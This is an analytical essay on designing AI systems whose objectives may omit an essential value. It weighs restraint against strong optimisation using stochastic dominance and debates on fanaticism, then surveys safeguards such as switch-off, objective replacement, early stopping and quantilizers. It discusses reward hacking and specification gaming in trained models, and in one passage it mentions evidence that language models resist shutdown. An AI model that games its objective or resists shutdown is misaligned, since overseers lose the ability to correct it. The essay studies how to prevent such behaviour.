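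A supporter of restraint can't get around the test by raising the loss. If *p* is the credence and −*L* is the result when the value is essential, the last term in the inequality becomes *p* × e^(−*L*/*b*), which can't fall below zero however large *L* is. Restraint can therefore dominate only if *b* is greater than 0.2/−ln(1 − *p*), which is about 0.2/*p* when *p* is small. At a credence of one in a million, raising the loss from a million to a trillion lowers the required *b* only from 201,400 to 200,000. Under expected value, by contrast, the break-even credence falls towards zero as the loss grows. Bostrom's mugger succeeded by improving his offer, but under this test further improvements soon make almost no difference.

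The test is also sensitive to evidence. In the next table, the loss is total, as in the original example.

| *b* | Strong optimisation dominates at a credence | Restraint dominates at a credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 7.7% | above 38.1% |
| 1 | below 12.9% | above 28.7% |
| 10 | below 19.2% | above 20.8% |
| 100 | below 19.9% | above 20.1% |

If the designers' credence falls between the two figures in a row, either design is permissible. As the background widens, both figures approach 20%, the break-even credence under expected value. When *b* is 1, designers with a credence of 30% must choose restraint, but if their research lowers that credence to 1%, they must choose strong optimisation.

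Tarsney gives similar results for saving lives. He sets *b* at about 167 lives, which makes the agent 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within a range worth 1,000 lives. The agent can either do nothing or act, with a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two people. Acting has the higher expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the act might instead save 2,000 people, it has the higher expected value when the chance is above 0.025%, but it dominates only when the chance is above about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

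Tarsney suggests that avoiding stochastically dominated options may be all that rationality requires. Without background uncertainty, this theory would be far too permissive, since it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. With enough background uncertainty, the theory closely follows expected value in ordinary cases and leaves extreme gambles optional. The Pascalian designers may then choose restraint, but they can't call others irrational for not choosing it.

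### How wide is the background?

The figures for *b* are meaningless without a defined unit, because they measure uncertainty about the rest of the world relative to what is at stake in the choice.

Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe should be very uncertain about it. As a cautious minimum, he suggests that the range containing half the probability should be worth about a billion lives. Suppose that one unit in the designers' example is worth 1,000 lives, which might be true of a medical system. Then *b* is about 720,000, and restraint dominates in the Pascalian version too. Both arguments now pass the test, so it no longer separates them. Tarsney anticipates and accepts such results. He argues that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about which gambles are Pascalian, so we should change our minds about the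 gambles. But with *b* at 720,000, restraint cannot dominate at a credence below about one in 3.6 million, however large the loss.

If a unit is instead the whole future of humanity, a billion lives is far too few. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that civilisation might support 10⁵² lives. On that figure, *b* would be less than 10⁻⁴³, and restraint wouldn't dominate even at a credence of 30%.

But Tarsney believes that a billion is much too low. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe has between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, and the whole universe must be many times larger, with no known upper limit. If other civilisations exist, some may have futures as large as ours, and the average life in them may be good or bad. For restraint to dominate at 30%, the range containing half the probability has to be about 1.2 times as wide as the stakes. Someone who thinks there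 could be thousands of civilisations like ours could easily have a range that wide.

Restraint is unlikely to pass this test for someone who suspects that we are alone. Suppose the designers think there is a 30% chance that the rest of the universe contains almost nothing of value. For a target of 0.9, that possibility gives strong optimisation an advantage of at least 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Restraint can gain at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 from all the other possibilities, so it can't dominate. Spreading out the other possibilities makes dominance even harder, because fewer of them fall where restraint gains. If they follow a double-exponential curve with *b* at 10, even a 1% chance that we are alone prevents dominance, and few people could honestly put the chance lower than that.

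The shape of the distribution's tails also matters. Tarsney's sufficient condition requires tails that shrink no faster than exponentially, but a bell curve's tails shrink faster. With a bell curve, restraint never dominates, however wide the curve is. If the standard deviation is 1,000 units, restraint falls behind only for targets more than 1,000 standard deviations above the average, which is so unlikely that no sensible designer would take it into account. Tarsney replies that anyone who gives some credence to a distribution with fatter tails ends up with fat tails overall, because the fattest-tailed distribution in a mixture determines how the mixture behaves far from the centre. He is right about the mathematics, but it is strange for a design choice to depend on events that remote.

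Small chances that favour strong optimisation raise a similar difficulty. Suppose strong optimisation has a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding 17 units instead of 1. This adds less than 0.00000002 to its expected value. But with *b* at 1, it makes strong optimisation more likely than restraint to reach very high targets, so restraint no longer dominates. A tiny probability can therefore easily prevent one design from being compulsory, though it can't easily make the other compulsory.

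When restraint fails to dominate for reasons like these, both designs are permissible. This doesn't refute the argument for restraint, but the designers have to choose between the two on some other ground, such as expected value.

### Does value simply add up?

Tarsney also assumes that the total value is the sum of the value the choice produces and the value of everything else. This assumption is doubtful if an essential value needs to exist only *somewhere* in the universe.

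Suppose a world with amounts *x* and *y* of two values is worth √(*xy*), so that the elasticity of substitution is 1 and a world lacking either value is worth nothing. Our part of the universe will have 1 unit of each value, unless a system strongly optimises for the first, in which case it will have 2 units of the first and none of the second. The rest of the universe has 100 units of each.

If every civilisation needs both values for itself, we should apply the formula to each part separately and add the results. Our part is then worth 1 if we keep both values and 0 under strong optimisation, whatever happens elsewhere. If the values have to exist only somewhere, we should add the amounts before applying the formula. If the rest of the universe has 100 units of each value, keeping both gives √(101 × 101), or 101, and strong optimisation gives √(102 × 100), or about 100.995, so the loss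 shrinks from 1 to about 0.005. But if the rest of the universe had 100 units of the first value and none of the second, the loss would be √(101 × 1), or about 10, because our part would be the only source of the second value.

In the last two cases, the size of the loss depends on the background, so Tarsney's theorems don't apply. The right formula probably varies from value to value. Oranges on another continent don't prevent a student's scurvy, and friendship in another galaxy doesn't help a lonely person here. But the survival of some kind of music, or the knowledge of some deep truth, might matter only once. Designers worried about losing such a value should ask how likely it is to exist elsewhere.

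Restraint also can't dominate if the rest of the world has a highest possible value, because only strong optimisation can then reach totals within 0.2 of the highest possible total. Supporters of restraint who rely on dominance can therefore assume a limit on how much is at stake in our part of the universe, but not on the total value of the universe.

### Is the background independent of the choice?

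The theorems also require the value of everything else to be independent of which option people choose and how it turns out. Parts of the universe that the AI system could affect therefore don't belong in the background.

Independence is plausible when the designers' doubt is about facts. Learning whether human bodies need some nutrient tells us very little about the value of distant galaxies. Independence is much less plausible when the doubt is about which account of value is right. If beauty is essential, every distant civilisation without it is worth less than we thought, so the rest of the universe is worse in the same case in which strong optimisation goes wrong here.

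Suppose the designers would lower their estimate of everything else by *d* if they learned that beauty is essential. For very high targets, this multiplies the weight of the essential case by e^(−*d*/*b*). With a wide background and a credence of 30%, 0.24 × e^(−*d*/*b*) must still be greater than 0.14, so *d* must be less than about 0.54*b*. Widening the background doesn't guarantee this, because much of its width comes from not knowing how many civilisations there are, and more civilisations also make *d* larger.

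### How dominance supports fanaticism

Tarsney uses background uncertainty to resist fanaticism, while Wilkinson uses it to argue for fanaticism, by showing that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events that seem irrelevant.

Wilkinson's argument extends an old objection to the view that we should maximise average wellbeing. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends on whether the child would raise or lower the average for everyone who ever lives, so they might need to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd for a decision to depend on events it can't affect.

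A limit on value can have the same consequence. Suppose designers measure a world with total value *V* by *V*/(1 + *V*), which can never exceed 1. Their break-even credence for restraint is about 11% if nothing else has any value, and about 20% if ancient Egypt contributed 100 units. At a credence of 15%, they should choose restraint in the first case and strong optimisation in the second, so their choice depends on how much value ancient Egypt contributed.

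People could avoid this by insisting that adding the same *known* amount to every outcome never changes which option is better. But Wilkinson argues that those who reject fanaticism then face a different problem. Suppose someone holds that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than 1 unit of value for certain. Suppose they are also uncertain how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contributed, and this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails, with a scale of at least a million units. Once the prize is large enough, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain unit, so they have to take it. But they also know that if they learned what the Indus Valley contributed, they would go back to the certain unit, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson considers it irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism, to choose an option while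 knowing that any possible discovery would remove the reason for choosing it.

The designers are in a similar position if they rely on dominance alone. At a credence of 30% with *b* at 1, they must choose restraint, but if they learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained, they could choose either design. Designers who rely on expected value don't have this problem, because adding a fixed amount to both designs doesn't change the difference between them.

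Wilkinson also doubts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people are poor judges of small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. This weakens the intuition but doesn't support fanaticism, since people who can't tell small probabilities apart may give them too much weight or too little.

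### Russell's analysis

Russell found that the principles behind Wilkinson's argument, and behind a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, undermine fanaticism as easily as they support it.

One such principle is that distant events never matter, even when we are uncertain about them. Russell shows that this conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let lottery *W* be the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes instead of dollars. Then toss a bonus coin. If it lands heads, lottery *X* creates 1 life and lottery *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many lives as *W*. If it lands tails, the outcomes for *X* and *Y* are reversed.

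*X* and *Y* each give a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. *W* gives the same chances with one more life in every prize, so it dominates both. If distant events never matter, it should be better to have *W* both here and in a distant galaxy than to have *X* here and *Y* there. But *X* and *Y* together always create twice as many lives as *W*, so the two combinations always create the same number of lives. Anyone who accepts dominance and thinks that only the number of lives matters therefore has to accept that distant events sometimes matter in strange ways.

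Russell's other result concerns a central assumption of the Indus Valley argument, that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Together with stochastic dominance, this assumption implies that fanaticism is *false*, so Wilkinson's premises can't all be true. The conflict arises in gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which a fanatic has to rank above any prize the game could pay, as in the money pump with tickets. If the second of two such games has slightly better prizes, it dominates the first, but once the fanatic learns the second game's result, the first looks better. A fanatic can therefore predict a change of mind just as surely as the person waiting for news from the Indus Valley.

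People who reject fanaticism on these grounds have to give something up. They can either limit the value of the whole universe, and let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, or limit the value of each part of the universe separately and add up the parts. On the second view, what happened in Egypt doesn't affect their choices, but a galaxy can run out of room for improvement, and then nothing that happens in it can make up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell finds this strange. Supporters of restraint may find it less strange, since they already believe that some losses can't be made up for. Because the total then has an upper limit, they couldn't claim that restraint dominates, but they could still defend it by its expected value.

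Russell doesn't think either argument for fanaticism succeeds, but he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. He also points out that Tarsney's theory only partly rejects fanaticism, because it treats extreme gambles as neither better nor worse than safe options. Wilkinson (2023) answers Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* and maintains that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be defended. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) oppose him in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, which Cross and colleagues describe as "a direct rebuttal" of his case.

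### Would being fanatical refute the argument?

A critic who calls the argument for restraint fanatical usually assumes that fanatical arguments are bad. That is a reasonable starting point, because most people find fanaticism hard to believe, but Wilkinson and Russell show that rejecting it also has strange consequences. The critic therefore has to say which of these to accept.

The moderate version of the argument, with a credence of 30% and a limited loss, doesn't depend on whether fanaticism is true. Someone who puts a limit on value can accept it, and so can a fanatic who thinks the figures in the example cover everything at stake.

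A supporter who needs an enormous loss to make up for a minute credence does depend on something like fanaticism, but gains less from Wilkinson's defence than it may seem. Fanaticism gives remote chances of great benefit the same weight as remote chances of great harm, so it doesn't inherently favour caution. Suppose a fanatic with a credence of 30% also thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that strong optimisation would produce 10 billion units of value. That chance adds 10 to the expected value of strong optimisation, so restraint, at 0.8, does far worse. To restore the case for restraint, the supporter has to find an equally remote disaster that is even larger, and the critic can then respond with a larger remote benefit.

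Cross and colleagues point out that if nothing limits the value of the best states of the world, a machine can keep raising its expected value while making a worthless world almost certain, by creating a tiny chance of better and better states. Their definition of an optimiser excludes such machines, and they note that philosophers disagree about whether the behaviour would be a fault. If value is limited, the problem disappears, because a small enough probability of even the best possible state adds almost nothing to expected value.

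## What the argument implies for the design of AI systems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that guarding against the worst case requires switching an AI system off in a version of their model where people can intervene. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a proxy objective or turns it off. The designer knows that the system will raise its score on the proxy, but not how. In the worst case, it raises an attribute the proxy mentions very slightly and lowers an omitted one enormously, which could make the world worse however briefly the system runs. A designer who follows **maximin**, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, therefore turns the system off immediately and gains nothing.

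Maximin ignores credences. Suppose switching off is worth 0, and a restrained design has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and leaving the world at −1. Restraint still has an expected value of almost exactly 0.8, but maximin requires switching off. It would require the same if the failure left the world at −0.001. Maximin is therefore more extreme than fanaticism, under which a less probable loss must be larger to decide the choice.

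### How much caution a credence buys

Designers who use expected value can choose how cautious to be, for example by reserving a share of the resources for the omitted value. On the replaceable account, this reserve is wasted, but on the essential account, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, even a small reserve saves a good deal of value. The table gives the share that maximises expected value.

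| Credence that the value is essential | Best share to reserve | Value left if it is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

At low credences, the best share is roughly the square of the credence, so for a credence of one in a million the best share is about a trillionth. Designers who reason this way always reserve something, but almost nothing when the possibility is remote.

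This is nearly as true on a scale with no lower limit. If the designers measure the essential case by the logarithm of its value, losing everything is infinitely bad, so they must reserve something at any credence above zero. But the best share is only about half the credence, or 0.5% at a credence of 1%. An unlimited scale leads to large sacrifices for tiny credences when protection is all or nothing, but to much smaller ones when a little protection requires giving up little.

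Both calculations assume that the designers know what to reserve the resources for. If they don't, they need a design that protects things nobody has listed, which is likely to give up more.

### When restraint is the danger

Restraint can also destroy something essential. Forethought lists many moral errors a future society could make and concludes that "there is often no safe option". A society that treats digital minds as property may wrong them terribly. If it gives them full voting rights, they may soon outnumber people and run everything, which would lose almost everything worthwhile if human values have special importance. Leaving most of space as an eternal nature reserve is the only good outcome on some views and a vast waste on others. On an unbounded account of value, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because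 people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Forethought also warns that a society too anxious about moral error could do harm by becoming "overbearing, meddling, risk-averse, or paranoid".

These possibilities correspond to the many gods in the reply to Pascal. The next table adds one of these possibilities to the designers' original example.

| | Nothing essential at risk | Omitted value is essential | What restraint gives up is essential |
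|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimisation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restrained design | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

If *p* is the credence that the omitted value is essential and *r* is the credence that restraint gives up something essential, restraint has the higher expected value when

*p* > 0.2 + 0.8*r*.

With *p* at 30% and *r* at 10%, restraint is still slightly better, at 0.72 against 0.70. Strong optimisation is better once *r* is above 12.5%, so a designer who has argued carefully for 30% still needs to estimate *r*.

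Restraint may also mean losing a larger ordinary benefit than the example allowed. If a medical system would find cures decades sooner without restraint, while a restrained version is still worth 0.8, the break-even credence rises quickly.

| Strong optimisation, if the value is replaceable | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 92% |

At a credence of 30%, the advice shifts to strong optimisation once it is worth more than about 1.14. But these figures assume that restraint rules out all the extra benefit. If the restrained system could achieve four fifths of what the strongly optimising one could, it would be worth 8 in the last row, and the break-even credence would return to 20%. So designers need to know whether restraint makes a system a little less effective or keeps it from its best results.

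### When opposed possibilities cancel

Suppose each of the two disasters in the table leaves the world at −*L* instead of 0. If they are equally likely, they cancel at every *L*, and strong optimisation is better because of its ordinary gain of 0.2. If they are not equally likely and *L* is large enough, the more likely one determines which design is better, however small both probabilities are. With *p* at 1 in a million and *r* at 0.9 in a million, restraint is better once *L* is above about 2 million. If the two figures are swapped, strong optimisation is better at every *L*. No study of human values could tell those two probabilities apart, so a designer who relies on enormous stakes is choosing the design by guessing at the seventh decimal place.

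At moderate probabilities, evidence can favour one side. A system short of resources takes them from whatever its objective omits, which is a definite reason to expect harm to omitted values. Restraint has no similar tendency to push things to their minimum. It mostly reduces progress on the proxy objective, which people already measure. If a slower medical system saves fewer lives, people can see this in its score and decide that the restraint is too strict. But they may not notice harm to a value the score omits until that value is gone.

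Designers can also usually relax restraint later, but they can't restore something a system has used up. This favours temporary restraint much more than permanent restraint. A civilisation that waits a century before settling other galaxies may lose very little, while one that rules it out for ever loses nearly everything if value is unbounded. But some losses from waiting are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients in the meantime.

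### Finding out first

If restraint is temporary, designers can use the time to learn whether the omitted value is essential. Suppose they run the restrained design for the first tenth of the system's working life while they study the question, and the study always gives the right answer. If the value is essential, they keep the restraint and end up with 0.8. If it is replaceable, they switch to strong optimisation and end up with 0.98, having given up a fifth of the gain for a tenth of the time. At a credence of 30%, the expected value is

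0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.926,

compared with 0.8 for permanent restraint and 0.7 for immediate strong optimisation. Waiting is better than immediate strong optimisation at any credence above about 2.4%. The break-even credence has fallen from 20% to 2.4% without anyone claiming a larger loss.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study is right nine times out of ten, whichever answer is true. If the designers start at 30% and the study finds that the value is replaceable, their credence falls to about 4.5%. That is far below the break-even credence of 20% in the original example, so they should relax the restraint, and the study has been useful. But if losing the value would leave the world at −9, the break-even credence is 2%. The designers should then keep the restraint whatever the result, so they might as well skip the study. A study that was right 99% of the time would be useful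 again. With a loss of a million, a useful study would have to be wrong less than about once in 2 million times.

Designers can therefore check whether they have become fanatical in practice by writing down, before a study starts, which results would make them relax the restraint. If no feasible study could produce such a result, they are open to the insensitivity charge.

A study may also fail to settle a doubt about ethics. People have disagreed for centuries about whether pleasure is the only good, and another year is unlikely to change that. Waiting is most useful when the doubt is about facts, such as what happens to a community when a recommendation service changes what its members see.

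### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several ways to get some benefit from a system with an incomplete objective. The simplest is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective omits. Then, if the objective values the attributes it includes as people do, every gain in its score is a real gain.

Their example service recommends videos or posts under the same limit on resources as before. Suppose it starts with 2 units of revenue, 4 of engagement, 6 of diversity and 6 of well-being, a total of 18. If the system must leave diversity and well-being unchanged, it ends up with about 3.7 units each of revenue and engagement. Revenue rises by more than engagement falls, so the total increases to about 19.5. This is close to the best possible total of 20 and well above the 14.1 the system would reach without the rule.

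It is difficult to tell a system to leave alone things that nobody has named. Researchers have tried penalising any change to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Such a penalty would also preserve whatever is wrong with the world now, just as a system built this way in ancient Rome would have protected slavery.

### Changing the objective

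A designer can also keep replacing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as roughly how much utility would change if it got slightly more of the available resources. In the recommendation example, the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. They proved that if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes and the system wastes nothing, a small enough rise in the system's score always makes the world better. The designer then has to replace the objective before the system goes too far. This works only if the system is slow compared with the people watching it, because weekly checks can't protect an omitted value that the system can use up in an hour.

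If the designer combines both methods, the system reaches the best possible state. At each step, the objective contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. In the example, the system first moves resources from diversity to revenue until there are about 4.9 units of each, which raises the total to 19.8. Then it does the same with well-being and engagement, which brings the total to just under 20.

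Neth objects that this takes far too much knowledge. The designer has to measure every attribute and how much it matters in every state, but designers use proxies because they can't do that. For the same reason, the method can't include a value that nobody has thought of. The method is useful when designers know what they have left out and can check on it occasionally.

The designer also has to remain able to change the objective. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

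### Stopping early

Neth also discusses a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether the world is improving, not how good it is. Neth says even that is difficult, because the harm may come late or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. If the missing value is essential, such a delay could be fatal, since people may notice the loss only after it is complete.

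In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents in simple worlds, such as grids, using proxies that differed from the true objective by varying amounts. As they increased the pressure to optimise, performance on the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, stopping optimisation early could not have helped. They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but it may stop too soon, and it requires a known limit on how far the proxy can be from the true objective, which designers worried about a forgotten value don't have.

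Language models provide a more recent test. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation, but it also makes the top answer more likely to have won because it was overrated than because it is good. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as *n* grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises and then falls, their algorithm finds the *n* at which it peaks.

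But the algorithm needs examples of true quality to learn from. If the people who supply them have overlooked a value, the algorithm will find the peak of a curve that omits it. The theorem also allows quality to fall at first and then rise, in which case stopping at the first decline would be too early.

Finding the right moment to stop is hard even when every question has a known answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a model reasons for so long that it abandons a correct answer. A perfect rule, which used the known answers to stop each chain of reasoning at its best point, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for a smaller model and 2.5 for a larger one, while saving 39% of the text. Of the 44 practical rules tried on the smaller model, all those that saved text reduced accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.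 Early stopping is therefore a risky precaution, because it rarely helps and sometimes does a lot of harm.

### Choosing from the top tenth

A **quantilizer** limits optimisation in advance, so it doesn't rely on anyone noticing when things go wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises how it works. Designers start with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks the actions by its objective and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10%, whereas a maximiser would always take the top-ranked action, however strange.

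Taylor proved that the expected harm from choosing among the top 10% of actions is at most 10 times the expected harm from ordinary actions, because restricting the choice to a tenth of the actions makes each of them at most 10 times as likely. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would destroy an essential value, a system that picks from the top 10% chooses such a plan at most once in 1,000 times. A maximiser chooses such a plan every time if it has the highest score.

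*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. That suits designers who worry about omissions they can't name, but they still have to estimate how much harm ordinary actions do and decide how much risk to accept.

The next table uses invented scores to show how they might choose. It assumes that ordinary plans do an average of 0.001 units of harm that the score doesn't record.

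| Choose from | Average score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary plans | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| Top 10% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |

The top 1% has the best guarantee, just ahead of the top 10%. If ordinary plans did 10 times as much hidden harm, the guarantee would be 0.70 for the top 10% and −0.10 for the top 1%. So the right amount of restraint again depends on an estimate, and better evidence can raise or lower it. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers as the kind of design their results favour.

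Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because generating 10 answers makes any one answer at most 10 times as likely to appear. The guarantee weakens as *n* grows, which fits the rise and fall in quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that penalising unusual answers keeps quality improving.

Companies more often train a language model to score highly while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of an imperfect score grows exponentially as that penalty shrinks. If scores run from 0 to 1, a penalty of 0.1 in the ideal version of this training multiplies the odds of the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one by about 22,000, and a penalty of 0.05 multiplies them by about 485 million. A designer who relaxes the penalty slightly to get a better score may therefore give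 up much more protection than intended.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted the changes that training could make to a model. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the restricted model started exploiting shortcuts later and kept more of its ability to do the task. A delay is useful if people plan to stop the training anyway, but unlike Taylor's bound, it doesn't limit the final harm.

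### What quantilizers can't guarantee

Taylor's bound is about hidden harm, but actions can also have hidden benefits, and Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that these weaken the guarantee. Suppose ordinary plans look harmless on average only because a few very good ones make up for many that do some damage. The top 10% by score may include the damaging plans and none of the good ones. If an action can be better than its score by up to *c* units, the guarantee for the top 10% is lower by 9*c*.

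If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee, and a compromise between them has a worse one. So a quantilizer is the safest choice for designers who think the main danger is hidden harm, but may not be for those who think restraint could lose something of enormous value.

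Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wants a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The system trained to maximise the proxy leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. On the hopping task, choosing from the top 1% also did much better than imitating the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. The pinball game was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied.

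MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If a system chooses from the top 10% ten times in a row, a particular harmful sequence can be up to 10 billion times more likely than under ordinary behaviour. Designers can avoid this by having the system choose one complete plan, but then they need examples of complete plans.

The bound is also only as good as the ordinary actions it starts from. It makes unusual disasters unlikely, such as a trading system that crashes the stock market to make money, because hardly any human trader would do that. But it doesn't protect against harms that people do routinely without seeing them as harms, so a quantilizer based on the conduct of Roman landowners would have kept slaves.
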